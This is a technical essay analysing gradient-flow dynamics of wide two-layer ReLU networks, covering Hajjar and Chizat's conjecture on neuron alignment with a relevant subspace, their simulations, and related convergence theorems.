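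The first push has the same direction in every dimension. The target $\|x_H\|$ is proportional to the average of $\max(0,v\cdot x)$ over all unit vectors $v$ in $H$, so $G_0$ is an average of correlations between a neuron along $u$ and neurons along these $v$. Averaged over $v$ and $-v$, the correlation is proportional to $t\arcsin t+\sqrt{1-t^2}$ with $t=u\cdot v$. The derivative of this expression is $\arcsin t$, so the correlation increases with $|t|$. If $u$ is at an angle $\theta$ to $H$ and $z$ is the direction of $u$'s projection onto $H$, then $t=\cos\theta\,(z\cdot v)$. Moving $u$ closer to $H$ increases $|t|$ for almost every $v$, so it also increases $G_0$.

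### How the push changes as the network learns

The first push comes from the target alone, because the network outputs zero. As the network's output grows, neurons also act on one another through the residual. In the plane, the correlation between two neurons of unit mass whose directions are an angle $\gamma$ apart is

$$K(\gamma)=\frac{(\pi-\gamma)\cos\gamma+\sin\gamma}{4\pi},$$

which falls from 1/4 when they point the same way to zero when they point in opposite directions. A positive neuron lowers $G$ at every other direction by its mass times $K$, and a negative neuron raises it by the same amount. Positive neurons therefore repel each other, as do negative neurons, while a positive and a negative neuron attract each other. This resembles electric charge, except that the charges here can grow and shrink. The target $|x_1|$ acts like two fixed negative neurons of mass 1, one along $+x_1$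 and one along $-x_1$. At first these are the only forces that don't cancel, so they pull in the positive neurons and drive the negative ones away.

The forces on the neurons change considerably while the neurons are still turning. Let $M$ be the net mass, the total positive mass minus the total negative mass. It starts at zero and initially rises by $4/\pi^2\approx0.41$ per unit of time, so it becomes comparable to the target's value of 2 within several units. Even at the initial speed, a positive neuron near $H$ needs about four units to reduce its angle by a factor of $e$.

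Suppose, to see the effect, that the net mass is still spread evenly over all directions. The network then outputs $M/\pi$ on every input on the unit circle, and

$$G(\theta)=G_0(\theta)-\frac{M}{\pi^2}.$$

The new term is constant, so it affects how fast neurons grow but not how fast they turn. Once $M$ exceeds $\pi/2\approx1.57$, $G$ is negative at $H^\perp$. At $M=2$ the output is $2/\pi\approx0.64$, the average of $|x_1|$ over the circle. This is too small on $H$, where the target is 1, and too large at $H^\perp$, where the target is 0. $G$ is then about $+0.047$ at $\theta=0$ and $-0.043$ at $\theta=\pi/2$. Negative neurons more than about 44 degrees from $H$ now gain mass, and those at $H^\perp$ gain nearly 9 percent per unit of time. The negative neurons have been turning towards these angles.

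Even spreading exaggerates the effect, because by this stage some of the positive mass has moved closer to $H$. If the net mass is 2 but its density is proportional to $\cos^2\theta$, so that it is twice the average on $H$ and zero at $H^\perp$, then

$$G(\theta)=G_0(\theta)-\frac{2}{\pi^2}-\frac{2\cos2\theta}{9\pi^2}.$$

The pushes are about half as strong, but they have the same signs:

| Net mass | $G$ on $H$ | $G$ at 45° | $G$ at $H^\perp$ | $G'$ at 45° |
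|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, at the start | 0.250 | 0.201 | 0.159 | −0.088 |
| 2, spread evenly | 0.047 | −0.002 | −0.043 | −0.088 |
| 2, density proportional to $\cos^2\theta$ | 0.025 | −0.002 | −0.021 | −0.043 |

The first push alone therefore does not justify the conjecture that the negative neurons lose all their mass. Hajjar and Chizat expect this loss because the target is never negative, so the most natural final state has no negative neurons. While misaligned positive neurons make the output too large near $H^\perp$, negative mass there lowers the error, but it no longer does so once the positive neurons have aligned.

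An extreme arrangement shows what could happen then. Suppose all the positive mass, $P$ in total, lies on $H$, and the remaining negative mass, $n$ in total, lies at $H^\perp$, with each group split equally between its two opposite directions. Neurons at these two angles don't turn, so only the totals change. The residual is $(1-\tfrac P2)|x_1|+\tfrac n2|x_2|$, which gives

$$G(0)=\frac{2-P}{8}+\frac{n}{4\pi},\qquad G\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\big)=\frac{2-P}{4\pi}+\frac n8.$$

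When $n$ is small, the positive mass quickly settles where $G(0)$ is nearly zero, at $P\approx2+2n/\pi$, slightly above its final value of 2. Substituting this into the second formula gives $\dot n\approx-(\tfrac14-\tfrac1{\pi^2})n^2$, so the negative mass decays like $6.7/t$ and vanishes as $t$ grows. The error also falls like $1/t$, which is slow enough to let the negative mass vanish.

But the arrangement is unstable. A positive neuron at a small angle $\theta$ from $H$ now moves away from $H$ at a speed of about $n\theta/(2\pi)$, because the leftover negative mass attracts it. Negative neurons slightly off $H^\perp$ move back towards $H$ for the same reason. In a real network, neurons don't reach $H$ or $H^\perp$ exactly, so a proof of the conjecture must handle this late attraction as well as the early separation. In Hajjar and Chizat's simulations, the negative neurons do gather near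 $H^\perp$ and the positive ones near $H$.

### Targets that need both signs

The negative neurons are unnecessary only because of the choice of target, $|x_1|$. The linear function $x_1=\max(0,x_1)-\max(0,-x_1)$ uses the same two directions but requires a negative neuron along $-x_1$. As a target, it acts on the network's neurons like a fixed negative neuron along $+x_1$ and a fixed positive one along $-x_1$.

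The angle to $H$ is no longer enough to describe the motion, because it does not distinguish $+x_1$ from $-x_1$. In the plane, the initial correlation between the target and a neuron along the unit vector $u$ is $u_1/4$. Positive neurons turn towards $+x_1$ and negative neurons towards $-x_1$, although in the mean-field limit the error vanishes before they reach those directions. A positive neuron that starts with $u_1<0$ loses mass until $u_1$ becomes positive, then gains it. The same happens with the signs reversed for negative neurons, so both groups help fit the target.

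With very few neurons, starting with output weights of only one sign can prevent the network from fitting the target. Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, trained networks with two neurons on a linear target and found that training got stuck only when both output weights started with the same sign, which has probability 1/2. Two positive neurons can't produce a negative output, so if neither changes sign the network can't fit the target. As *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) notes, $m$ neurons with random signs include both signs with probability $1-1/2^{m-1}$, so this is not a problem for wide networks. With four neurons, Tinaz and colleagues found that no single neuron aligned with the target direction, but the input weights in each sign group added up to the correct vector.

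A network with one neuron of each sign can still fail to learn the target. Tinaz and colleagues show that the population loss has infinitely many stationary points where both neurons face the same way along the target axis. At these points, the network fits the target exactly on the half of the inputs that activate the neurons and outputs zero on the other half. They prove that gradient descent from a small random start avoids these points with high probability if the signs differ and the number of samples is at least a constant times $d$.

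### What happens with finitely many examples

With finitely many examples the two signs can separate more completely, because a neuron can stop responding to individual examples. The clearest case is a set of $n$ training inputs that are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. Let $b$ be a neuron's input weight vector, and let example $x_i$ have label $y_i$. While the example activates the neuron,

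$$\frac{d}{dt}(b\cdot x_i)=\frac an\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big).$$

If the label is positive and the network's output is still too small, the activation $b\cdot x_i$ rises for a positive neuron and falls for a negative one. Once the negative neuron's activation reaches zero, the example stops affecting that neuron. For examples with negative labels, the roles are reversed.

Boursier and colleagues analyse the whole course of training in this setting, starting from very small weights. Neurons first change direction while their weights remain tiny. One group of positive neurons then grows until it fits all the positive labels. Only after that, a group of negative neurons grows and fits the negative labels. Their theorem requires at least one positive neuron that every positive example activates at the start of training, and at least one negative neuron that every negative example activates. With random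 initial weights, meeting this condition takes a number of neurons exponential in $n$.

*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to much narrower networks, with a width of order $\log n$ or more. In the limit of vanishingly small initialization, neurons activate one at a time. Each neuron fits the remaining unfitted examples that activated it at initialization and whose labels match its sign. As a result, the loss in an experiment with six neurons and 64 examples had long plateaus separated by sudden drops.

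The separation is sometimes less clean. *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks* (2023) describes a first phase of training in which some negative neurons become inactive on all the data. Others move to the boundary where the positive examples stop activating them, stay there, and grow slowly.

Exactly perpendicular inputs are rare, but random inputs in a sufficiently high dimension are nearly perpendicular. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* to analyse a network with one positive and one negative neuron, trained with finite steps. If the inputs have the same variance in every direction and the labels have similar magnitudes, their theorem requires the input dimension $d$ to be at least a constant times $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of examples. For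 100 examples, $d$ must be at least that constant times 10,000. The labels can otherwise be arbitrary and need not come from any target function.

They prove that, with high probability, the positive neuron ends up fitting exactly the examples with positive labels and the negative neuron exactly those with negative labels. Each is inactive on the other's examples. This separation happens in the first step, because the starting weights are so small that the labels dominate the update and make each neuron inactive on every example whose label has the opposite sign. The examples are nearly perpendicular, so they affect one another too weakly to undo this. From the second step onwards, each neuron performs ordinary linear regression on its own examples. The result is close but not equal to the exact fit with the smallest squared weights. For labels of order one, the distance between them is of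 order $\sqrt{n/d}$.

The theorem has some restrictive assumptions. Lai and colleagues fix the output weights at $+1$ and $-1$ and train only the input weights, so neurons cannot change sign. They consider this a reasonable approximation to training balanced layers together, but note that proofs of balance usually cover only gradient flow. The theorem also requires every example to activate both neurons at the start. In their simulations of a single positive neuron with a random start, positive examples that did not activate the neuron at the start never activated it later, so the neuron never fitted them. Their extension to more than two neurons requires the neurons to be active on separate sets of examples from the start.

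If every label is positive, as with the target $\|x_H\|$, the theorem implies that the negative neuron becomes inactive on the whole training set. It no longer affects the fit, but it keeps its weights and can still respond to new inputs. This can't happen in Hajjar and Chizat's setting, because their inputs cover the whole sphere evenly and a neuron without a bias responds to half of the sphere whichever way it points. A negative neuron's contribution can disappear there only if its mass shrinks to zero or other neurons cancel its output.

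## What the simulations show

Hajjar and Chizat tested their conjecture numerically by training a network on the target $\|x_H\|$ and measuring its output, and by simulating the equations for the angle to see where the neurons go.

### Training a network of 1,024 neurons

The network had 1,024 neurons and 20 inputs, and the target's relevant subspace had dimension 5. The weights were initialized as in the theory. Each step of gradient descent used 256 newly drawn examples, so on average each step followed the gradient of the population loss.

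Hajjar and Chizat then chose a random unit vector $u$ in $H$ and a unit vector $e$ in $H^\perp$, and plotted the output at $u+re$ against the distance $r$ and the training time. The target equals 1 at all these points, since moving along $e$ doesn't change the projection onto $H$. If the predictor had learned $H$, its output would not depend on $r$. The output varied with $r$ at every finite time, but this dependence faded as training went on.

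The loss constrains this plot most for $r$ between about 1.3 and 2.7. The point $u+re$ lies at an angle $\arctan r$ to $H$, so this range corresponds to angles of about 52 to 70 degrees, where most inputs lie in these dimensions. An error near $r=0$ adds little to the loss because few inputs are that close to $H$.

This experiment supports the weaker claim, that the predictor learns $H$. It doesn't test neuron alignment, because misaligned neurons whose effects cancel would produce an equally flat plot. The paper also omits the step size, so readers can't convert the number of steps into training time.

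### Simulating the angles

For the stronger claim, Hajjar and Chizat simulated the reduced equations with $d=30$ and $d_H=5$. They used 1,024 particles and initialized their signs, masses and angles as in the theory. Each particle represents neurons spread evenly over all directions at its angle, so the simulation has the exact symmetry of an infinitely wide network.

At each step, the program moved every particle according to the one-neuron equations for $c$ and $\theta$, estimating the integrals $G_t$ and $V_t$ from 1,000 new random samples. The main run took 20,000 steps of size 0.005.

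The positive mass gathered near $\theta=0$ and the negative mass near $\pi/2$, as expected from the conjecture and the forces at the start of training. If the positive neurons align with $H$ and the negative ones vanish, the total positive mass must approach a limit $\alpha$, which is $16/3\approx5.33$ for $d_H=5$, and the total negative mass must approach zero. Both totals moved quickly towards these limits until a critical time $t^*$, when the positive total first exceeded $\alpha$. Hajjar and Chizat report that both totals then slowly moved away from their limits, which means that the negative mass was growing. The angles changed slowly before $t^*$ and converged quickly afterwards.

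Hajjar and Chizat could not tell whether this came from the finite width and finite steps or from the exact equations. They repeated the simulation with steps of 0.00002, and the positive total still passed $\alpha$, but by less. Some negative particles also seemed to go slightly past $\pi/2$, which is impossible in the exact model.

### How much training time the runs covered

The rerun covered much less training time, so it is a weaker test than its small steps suggest. The printed update rule multiplies both $G_t$ and $V_t$ by $d=30$, so one unit of the program's time equals 30 units in the equations above.

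| | Main run | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Step size in the program | 0.005 | 0.00002 |
| Number of steps | 20,000 | 230,000 |
| Step size times number of steps | 100 | 4.6 |
| Time in the units of the equations | 3,000 | 138 |

The program must have included the factor of 30. Without it, the bound on $G_t$ from the root-mean-square error would keep any neuron's mass from growing by more than about 10.5 percent per unit of time. The positive total starts at ½, so it would need at least 22 units to reach 16/3 and could not have passed $\alpha$ in a run of 4.6 units.

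Ignoring the turning and keeping the mass of each sign evenly spread over all directions gives a rough estimate of $t^*$. Under these assumptions, the positive mass initially grows by about 5.8 percent per unit of time, slows as the output approaches the target, and passes $\alpha$ after about 120 units. Turning should make this happen somewhat earlier. In the main run, 120 units is step 800 out of 20,000, whereas the rerun stopped at 138 units, probably soon after the critical time. The excess should be small that early at any step size. The rerun's smaller margin is therefore poor evidence that large steps caused the excess, and the rerun was too short to test the slow drift that followed.

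The same estimate explains why the angles lagged behind. A positive neuron at the typical starting angle of 66 degrees initially turns towards $H$ at about 0.13 degrees per unit of time. At that speed it would turn 15 degrees in 120 units, during which the positive mass grew more than tenfold.

### Why the positive mass can exceed its limit

The exact equations also allow the positive total to pass $\alpha$. Averaged over all inputs on the sphere, the output of a neuron with mass 1 is the same whichever way the neuron points. The network's average output therefore depends only on the net mass, which is the positive total $P$ minus the negative total $n$. The aligned solution fits the target with $P=\alpha$ and $n=0$, so the average error is zero exactly when

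$$P-n=\alpha.$$

If the average error reaches zero while some negative mass $n$ is left, the positive total $P$ must exceed $\alpha$ by exactly $n$. In the estimate with evenly spread mass, $P$ grows at the same relative rate as $n$ shrinks, so their product stays at its starting value of ¼. The average error then approaches zero as $P$ approaches 5.38, about 1 percent above $\alpha$, and $n$ approaches 0.046.

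The later drift also has a plausible cause in the exact equations. In this evenly spread state, $G$ is about $+0.0025$ on $H$ and $-0.0005$ on $H^\perp$. Negative neurons near $H^\perp$ gain about 0.1 percent of their mass per unit of time, because the misaligned positive neurons make the output too large there. If the average error stays near zero, the positive total has to rise with the negative one, so both move away from their expected limits. This effect weakens as the positive neurons turn towards $H$. This removes the main reason for dismissing the drift as a numerical artefact, though it doesn't prove that the drift in the simulation had the same cause.

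### What happens to negative mass left at $H^\perp$

Once the angles have separated, the conjecture requires the drift to reverse. The arrangement from the previous section, with all the positive mass on $H$ and all the negative mass at $H^\perp$, shows how this could happen. The calculation for other dimensions goes the same way. For an input at angle $\varphi$ to $H$, the residual is

$$\Big(1-\frac P\alpha\Big)\cos\varphi+\frac n\beta\sin\varphi,$$

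where $\beta$ is the counterpart of $\alpha$ for $H^\perp$. Correlating this residual with neurons in $H$ and in $H^\perp$ gives

$$G(0)=\frac1\alpha\Big[\Big(1-\frac P\alpha\Big)\mathbb E\cos^2\varphi+\frac n\beta\,\mathbb E\cos\varphi\sin\varphi\Big],$$

$$G\big(\tfrac\pi2\big)=\frac1\beta\Big[\Big(1-\frac P\alpha\Big)\mathbb E\cos\varphi\sin\varphi+\frac n\beta\,\mathbb E\sin^2\varphi\Big].$$

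As in the plane, $P$ quickly settles where $G(0)=0$ when $n$ is small, which leaves an equation for $n$ alone.

For $d=2$ and $d_H=1$, these formulas reproduce the earlier decay of $n$ like $6.7/t$. For $d=30$ and $d_H=5$, $\beta$ is about 12.4, and the averages of $\cos^2\varphi$, $\sin^2\varphi$ and $\cos\varphi\sin\varphi$ are 1/6, 5/6 and 0.351. Then

$$P\approx\tfrac{16}{3}+0.91\,n,\qquad \dot n\approx-0.0012\,n^2.$$

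The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the coefficient of $n^2$ is negative in every dimension. So in this arrangement, the positive mass always settles above its limit, and the negative mass always decays in proportion to $1/t$. A positive total above $\alpha$ is compatible with the conjecture.

The decay is far too slow to appear in the simulation. Starting from $n=0.05$, the negative mass would take about 16,000 units of time to halve, more than five times the length of the main run. Even if all the initial negative mass of ½ were at $H^\perp$, 0.18 would remain after 3,000 units. Hajjar and Chizat interpret their results as a sign that, among many perfect fits, training selects the simple solution, with positive neurons on $H$ and no negative mass. The histograms support this for the directions of the positive neurons. The evidence that the negative mass vanishes is much weaker, because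 the reported drift was in the wrong direction and the run was too short to show a reversal.

These calculations follow from the equations for the angle but are not in Hajjar and Chizat's paper. They start from an arrangement chosen by hand, so they cannot show that a network starting with neurons in every direction would align. In the plane, a positive neuron near $H$ drifts away from it at the speed $n\theta/(2\pi)$ found earlier. With $n\approx6.7/t$, this becomes $\dot\theta\approx1.07\,\theta/t$, so the angle grows roughly in proportion to training time, as long as both the angle and its effect on the residual remain small.

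Positive neurons that move outward also slow the loss of negative mass. Leftover negative mass makes the output too low near $H^\perp$, and these neurons raise it again. This reduces $G(\pi/2)$, the quantity that makes the negative neurons shrink. The decay could then be slower than $1/t$, and the example doesn't rule out that it stops before all the negative mass is gone.

### The particles that passed 90 degrees

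The negative particles that went past $\pi/2$ need a different explanation, because with exact velocities, a time step of either size would cover only a small fraction of the remaining distance.

Random sampling could carry particles across $\pi/2$ in the main run. The exact velocity at $\pi/2$ is zero because the contributions from opposite directions in $H$ cancel. They don't cancel perfectly in a sample of 1,000, so a particle exactly at $\pi/2$ still moves a little at each step. The noise persists after the network fits the target, because the program estimates the network's output for each sampled input from a single random pair of coordinates. At a perfect aligned fit, the standard deviation of that estimate is about 1.4 times the target value. Near $\pi/2$, the resulting random movements would add up to about 3 degrees over the main run.

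In the rerun, the effects of sampling noise would add up to only about 0.04 degrees. Of the roughly 512 negative particles, the one closest to $\pi/2$ would typically start about 6 degrees away, and the exact velocity would bring it only a little more than halfway there in 138 units of time. Sampling noise is therefore too small to explain the crossing in the rerun. The crossing could come from how the histogram was binned, since Hajjar and Chizat merged the first bin beyond $\pi/2$ with the one before it, or from a mistake in the program. A separate implementation would be the easiest way to find out.

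### Later simulations

Hajjar's doctoral thesis, *A dynamical analysis of infinitely wide neural networks* (2024), presents the angle simulation again, with the same width, step sizes, number of samples and run length. It shows the same anomalies and also leaves them unexplained, so it adds little evidence.

Tsikouras and colleagues ran the closest later comparison, but with a linear target and Gaussian inputs. They trained both layers by stochastic gradient descent, one example at a time, on a fixed set of 2,000 examples. With 20 inputs, they ran 20 trials each at widths of 4, 16 and 64 neurons. In all 60 trials, the neurons aligned with the target direction before the network fitted the target.

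Another simulation trained a network with 1,000 neurons and two inputs. The largest angle between any neuron and the target direction selected by its sign first fell below 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, at step 3,540, and stayed below that value from step 4,340. The population loss did not fall below one millionth until step 6,440.

In Hajjar and Chizat's angle simulation, by contrast, the mass reached its expected level before the angles converged. Much of the difference probably comes from the size of the initial weights. Tsikouras and colleagues start with very small weights, so the neurons have plenty of time to turn before their mass reaches the level needed to fit the target. In Hajjar and Chizat's setting, the positive mass has to grow only about elevenfold, and the initial turning force is weak.

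Even with very small initial weights, alignment is less secure once the network is close to fitting the target. In the analysis by Tsikouras and colleagues, the force that returns neurons to the target directions weakens as the mass of each sign approaches its final value, and can turn slightly negative if the mass overshoots. Their proof bounds the resulting movement until the network fits the target, but doesn't cover training that continues indefinitely. They also leave open what happens with larger initial weights and richer targets. A network can't fit their linear target without negative neurons, so their experiments cannot test whether negative mass disappears when a network can fit the target without it.

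## What convergence theorems guarantee and what a perfect fit would force

The simulations stopped too early to show where training ends. General theorems about wide networks cover infinite training time and guarantee a perfect fit if training converges, but many different arrangements of neurons fit $\|x_H\|$ perfectly.

### If training converges, it fits the target

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, proved that if the gradient flow of an infinitely wide two-layer network converges, its limit is a global minimum of the loss. For the target $\|x_H\|$ that minimum is zero, because neurons in $H$ can fit it exactly. The theorem's two main conditions are that doubling all of a neuron's weights quadruples its contribution, which is true of ReLU, and that the initial neurons cover every direction. No finite network meets the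 second condition. In a small example with a target made of 4 neurons, training failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and 100.

Chizat and Bach's theorem applies to a modified ReLU network in which each neuron has a fixed sign and its weights enter through their signed squares. They could not treat ordinary ReLU networks because ReLU has a kink at zero. Wojtowytsch later extended the result to those networks.

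The proof shows that a network can't converge to a state with avoidable loss, because some of its neurons would grow without limit there. Suppose that $G_t$ and its derivative $V_t$ converge to a function $G$ of the angle and its derivative, and that $G$ is positive somewhere. Choose a level $\eta>0$ below the maximum of $G$ such that $G$ has a nonzero slope wherever it equals $\eta$. The angles where $G>\eta$ form intervals. Positive neurons move towards larger values of $G_t$, so once $G_t$ is close enough to $G$, those at the edge of such an interval move inwards and none can leave. Inside the interval, every positive neuron grows at a rate of at least $\eta$, so the mass there grows exponentially.

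The interval always contains some mass, because the network starts with mass at every angle and the flow can't empty an interval in finite time. Where $G$ is negative, negative neurons grow in the same way. But a network that converges has finite limiting mass, so $G$ must be zero at every angle.

It follows that the loss is zero. If $G$ is zero everywhere, the residual $R$ is uncorrelated with every ReLU neuron. The target and the network's output are both combinations of ReLU neurons, so $R$ is too. $R$ is therefore uncorrelated with itself, which means $\mathbb E[R^2]=0$.

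Wojtowytsch gets by with a weaker assumption. The average squared weight can grow at most linearly with time, which already rules out exponential growth. With Hajjar and Chizat's initialization, the bound on the total mass of both signs at time $t$ is

$$2+\frac{d_H}{2d}\,t.$$

The loss therefore reaches its minimum if $G_t$ converges, whether or not the neurons do. Wojtowytsch also proves the converse. $G_t$ always converges along some sequences of times, but nobody has shown that all such sequences have the same limit.

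Hajjar and Chizat's network doesn't quite meet the conditions of Wojtowytsch's theorem. The theorem requires neurons in every open cone of the region $|a|<\|b\|$, but their network starts with $|a|=\|b\|$, on the boundary of that region. The argument still works because it only needs positive and negative neurons at every angle.

The general theorem also makes the technical assumption that a suitable level $\eta$ exists. Wojtowytsch proves this for two-dimensional inputs and gives evidence that it can fail in dimensions eight and above. For the target $\|x_H\|$ it holds in every dimension, because $G$ is a continuously differentiable function of one angle, and Sard's theorem implies that almost every level of such a function is suitable.

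The assumption of convergence is harder to remove. The loss always settles because it never increases, but the neurons could keep drifting while the loss approaches a positive value. Chizat and Bach don't expect this to happen, but they couldn't rule it out under useful assumptions.

Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, extended the escape argument to smooth activation functions such as GELU and to a single attention layer, a building block of language models. Their proof needs only linear growth of the squared output weights, because a distribution of neurons that converges in Wasserstein distance has a bounded average squared weight. They still assume that the flow converges, and their smoothness conditions exclude ReLU, so their theorem does not help settle the conjecture. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal and Diffusion Transports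 in Machine Learning*, notes that the original theorem also gives no estimate of how many neurons are enough.

### A convergence rate for smooth targets

Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies*, removed the assumption of convergence in one case. They study ReLU networks with inputs uniform on the sphere, as Hajjar and Chizat do, but with positive neurons only. The distribution of mass over directions is then a nonnegative measure, and training has to turn it into another nonnegative measure, whose output is the target.

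They prove that the loss falls at least as fast as a power of time if the network starts close enough to the target. In the notation used here, with an even input dimension $d$ and $s=(d+2)/2$, the loss is at most a constant times

$$t^{-(\gamma+s)/(s-1)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the number of derivatives that the initial density has, in the mean-square sense. The theorem requires $\gamma\ge s-1$ and one more derivative for the target's density. Both densities must be symmetric under $u\mapsto-u$ and must stay above some positive constant in every direction. For inputs in the plane and $\gamma=1$, the loss falls at least like $t^{-3}$.

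These hypotheses exclude $\|x_H\|$. The measure that represents it has all its mass on the unit sphere of $H$, so it has no density and no mass in other directions. Chizat and colleagues point out that adding a large enough constant to a smooth target makes its measure positive everywhere, because the constant adds mass uniformly over the sphere. Doing this for $\|x_H\|$ would restore the lower bound, but the original mass would still be concentrated on $H$. Their version of the theorem for target functions also requires at least $d+2$ derivatives in the mean-square sense, which is 32 for $d=30$. The function $\|x_H\|$ has a kink where $x_H=0$, and for $d_H=5$ it has fewer than 3.5 such derivatives (fractional orders are allowed).

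The smoothness is needed because ReLU networks are slow to correct fine detail in the distribution of directions. Close to a uniform density, an error that oscillates $k$ times around the sphere takes time of order $k^d$ to fade when $k$ is large. Doubling the number of oscillations multiplies this time by about 4 in the plane and by about a billion in 30 dimensions. A distribution concentrated on $H$ has far more fine detail to correct than a smooth density does.

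Hajjar and Chizat's network also starts differently. Its initial output is zero, which isn't close to the target, and it contains both signs. The close start may be required partly because of a limitation of the proof. When Chizat and colleagues ran experiments with 800 neurons and inputs in the plane, every run converged, including those that started far from the target. But they warn that finite ReLU networks can have spurious local minima.

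When both signs are allowed, positive and negative mass can cancel, so there is no single limit to prove convergence to. The restriction to one sign avoids this more basic obstacle, which Chizat and colleagues give as one reason the case with both signs is harder.

The theorem's rates would contradict the conjecture if they held for both signs. The exponent of $t$ in the loss is always below $-2$, so the root-mean-square error falls faster than $1/t$ and its integral over all time is finite. A finite integral would keep the negative mass from vanishing. The conjecture therefore requires slower convergence than the theorem provides for smooth targets.

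### Every perfect fit has the same net measure

Suppose now that the network does fit $\|x_H\|$ perfectly. This determines the net measure completely.

The target has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so by the symmetry of the dynamics, opposite directions always carry the same positive mass and the same negative mass. Write $\nu=\nu^+-\nu^-$ for the net measure. Since $\max(0,z)=\tfrac12(z+|z|)$, the output is

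$$f(x)=\frac12\int u\cdot x\,d\nu(u)+\frac12\int|u\cdot x|\,d\nu(u)=\frac12\int|u\cdot x|\,d\nu(u).$$

The first integral vanishes because the contributions from $u$ and $-u$ cancel. The remaining integral is the cosine transform of $\nu$, so called because $u\cdot x$ is the cosine of the angle between $u$ and $x$ when both have length 1. Two different measures that are symmetric under $u\mapsto-u$ always have different cosine transforms.

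In the plane, this follows from the Fourier series

$$|\cos\varphi|=\frac2\pi+\frac4\pi\Big(\frac{\cos2\varphi}{3}-\frac{\cos4\varphi}{15}+\frac{\cos6\varphi}{35}-\cdots\Big).$$

The cosine transform multiplies each even Fourier component of $\nu$ by a fixed multiple of the matching coefficient in this series. None of these coefficients is zero, so the output determines every even component of $\nu$. A symmetric measure has no odd components, so the output determines the whole measure. In higher dimensions, spherical harmonics replace sines and cosines, and the even coefficients are again all nonzero. Chizat and colleagues use this to show that the loss is comparable to a squared distance between symmetric measures, so it is zero only if the measures are equal.

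It remains to find one net measure that fits. Spread a positive mass $\alpha$ evenly over the unit sphere of $H$. By symmetry, the average of $|u\cdot x|$ over that sphere is proportional to $\|x_H\|$. The output equals the target when

$$\alpha=\frac{2\sqrt\pi\,\Gamma\big(\tfrac{d_H+1}{2}\big)}{\Gamma\big(\tfrac{d_H}{2}\big)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. This gives $\alpha=2$ for $d_H=1$, $\pi$ for $d_H=2$ and $16/3$ for $d_H=5$. The input dimension $d$ does not matter.

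By uniqueness, every perfect fit that respects the symmetries has this net measure. In terms of the angle to $H$, the positive and negative distributions must be

$$\tau^+=\alpha\,\delta_0+\zeta,\qquad\tau^-=\zeta,$$

where $\delta_0$ is a unit of mass at angle zero and $\zeta$ is any nonnegative distribution of mass over the angles. Cancelling mass, which Hajjar and Chizat mention as a possibility, is therefore all that a perfect fit leaves undetermined. The conjecture is that $\zeta=0$.

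The same argument applies to $x_1^2$, the earlier example of a target that aligned neurons can't fit. In the plane, the only symmetric net measure that fits it on the unit circle has density

$$\tfrac32\cos^2\theta-\tfrac12,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle to the $x_1$ axis. The density is positive up to about 55 degrees and negative beyond that. A perfect fit to this target requires neurons spread over almost all directions, including negative ones around the irrelevant axis.

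A small loss constrains the neurons much less than a loss of exactly zero. In the plane, we can replace each of the two neurons that compute $|x_1|$ with two neurons turned by an angle $\delta$ to either side, each with mass $1/(2\cos\delta)$. These four neurons compute $|x_1|$ exactly on every input more than $\delta$ away from the $x_2$ axis. For small $\delta$, the loss is about $\delta^3/(3\pi)$. At $\delta = 10$ degrees, this is only 0.2 percent of the initial loss of ¼, although every neuron is 10 degrees from $H$.

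### What remains to prove

A proof of the conjecture has to establish that the loss vanishes, that the masses stay bounded, and that $\zeta=0$.

If the loss vanishes, the predictor learns $H$. If the masses also stay bounded, the two angle distributions approach the form above, though $\zeta$ might keep changing. Neuron alignment then requires any remaining $\zeta$ to lie at angle zero. The conjecture is slightly stronger than alignment because it also excludes cancelling pairs of neurons inside $H$.

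**The loss.** The general theorems show that the loss vanishes if $G_t$ converges. For this target one can derive another criterion from the equations for the angle. Let $P$ and $n$ be the total positive and negative mass, and let $L_t$ be the loss. The total mass $P+n$ changes at the rate $2\,\mathbb E[R_tf_t]$. Substituting $f_t=f^*-R_t$, and using the fact that the target equals the output of mass $\alpha$ on $H$, gives

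$$\frac{d}{dt}(P+n)=2\alpha\,G_t(0)-4L_t.$$

The total mass starts at 1 and can't become negative, and the loss never increases. Integrating over time therefore gives

$$L_t\le\frac{1+2\alpha\int_0^tG_s(0)\,ds}{4t}.$$

A positive neuron exactly in $H$ would grow by the factor $\exp\big(2\int_0^tG_s(0)\,ds\big)$ up to time $t$. If the loss stayed above some positive value, this factor would have to grow exponentially. Neurons that remained close to $H$ would also grow exponentially, which would violate the linear bound on the total mass. So the loss can fail to vanish only if the flow keeps pushing nearby neurons away from $H$ while $H$ remains a direction in which positive neurons grow. This seems unlikely, but the bound alone doesn't rule it out.

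As the loss tends to zero, so does the average error, and $P-n$ tends to $\alpha$. Bounding the negative mass is then enough to bound both masses. Wojtowytsch's linear bound is far too weak for this. With $d=30$ and $d_H=5$, it allows a total mass of 252 after the 3,000 units of time covered by Hajjar and Chizat's main run, whereas the expected limit is $16/3$. Wojtowytsch lists whether the average squared weight stays bounded as an open problem.

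A proof of the conjecture must bound the masses without assuming that the root-mean-square error has a finite integral over time. That assumption would bound them, because the identity for the total mass implies that $P+n$ is at most $1+2\alpha\int_0^tG_s(0)\,ds$. But it would also prevent the negative mass from vanishing, which would make the conjecture false.

**The cancelling mass.** A perfect fit has total mass $\alpha$ plus twice the mass of $\zeta$, so the conjectured limit, which has $\zeta=0$, is the perfect fit of least mass. Since $|a|=\|b\|$, the total mass is half the average squared weight of a neuron. Weight decay would therefore favour $\zeta=0$, but plain gradient flow has no term penalizing large weights. Every choice of $\zeta$ gives zero loss and zero velocity, so only the path of training can determine which one is reached.

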